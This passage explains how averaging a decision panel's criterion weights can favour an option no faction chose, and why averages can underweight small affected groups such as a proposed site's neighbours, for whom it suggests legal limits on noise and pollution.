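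Panel members will still disagree, and averaging their weights can produce a result that none of them would have chosen. Suppose half the panel wants 50/35/15 and the other half wants 10/35/55. With the invented scores, the first half's weights favour A and the second half's favour C. The average is 30/35/35, which favours B. This may be a fair compromise, since B is a close second for both halves. But the panel should discuss that result before announcing a winner.

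Averages are less fair to small groups. A nationally representative panel might include nobody who lives next to the proposed site, and a few hundred neighbours would barely affect the average even if they all took part. Giving noise and pollution more weight would help them a little, but a large enough economic score could still outweigh the harm. A legal limit on the noise and pollution that reach their homes would protect them whatever weights the panel chose.
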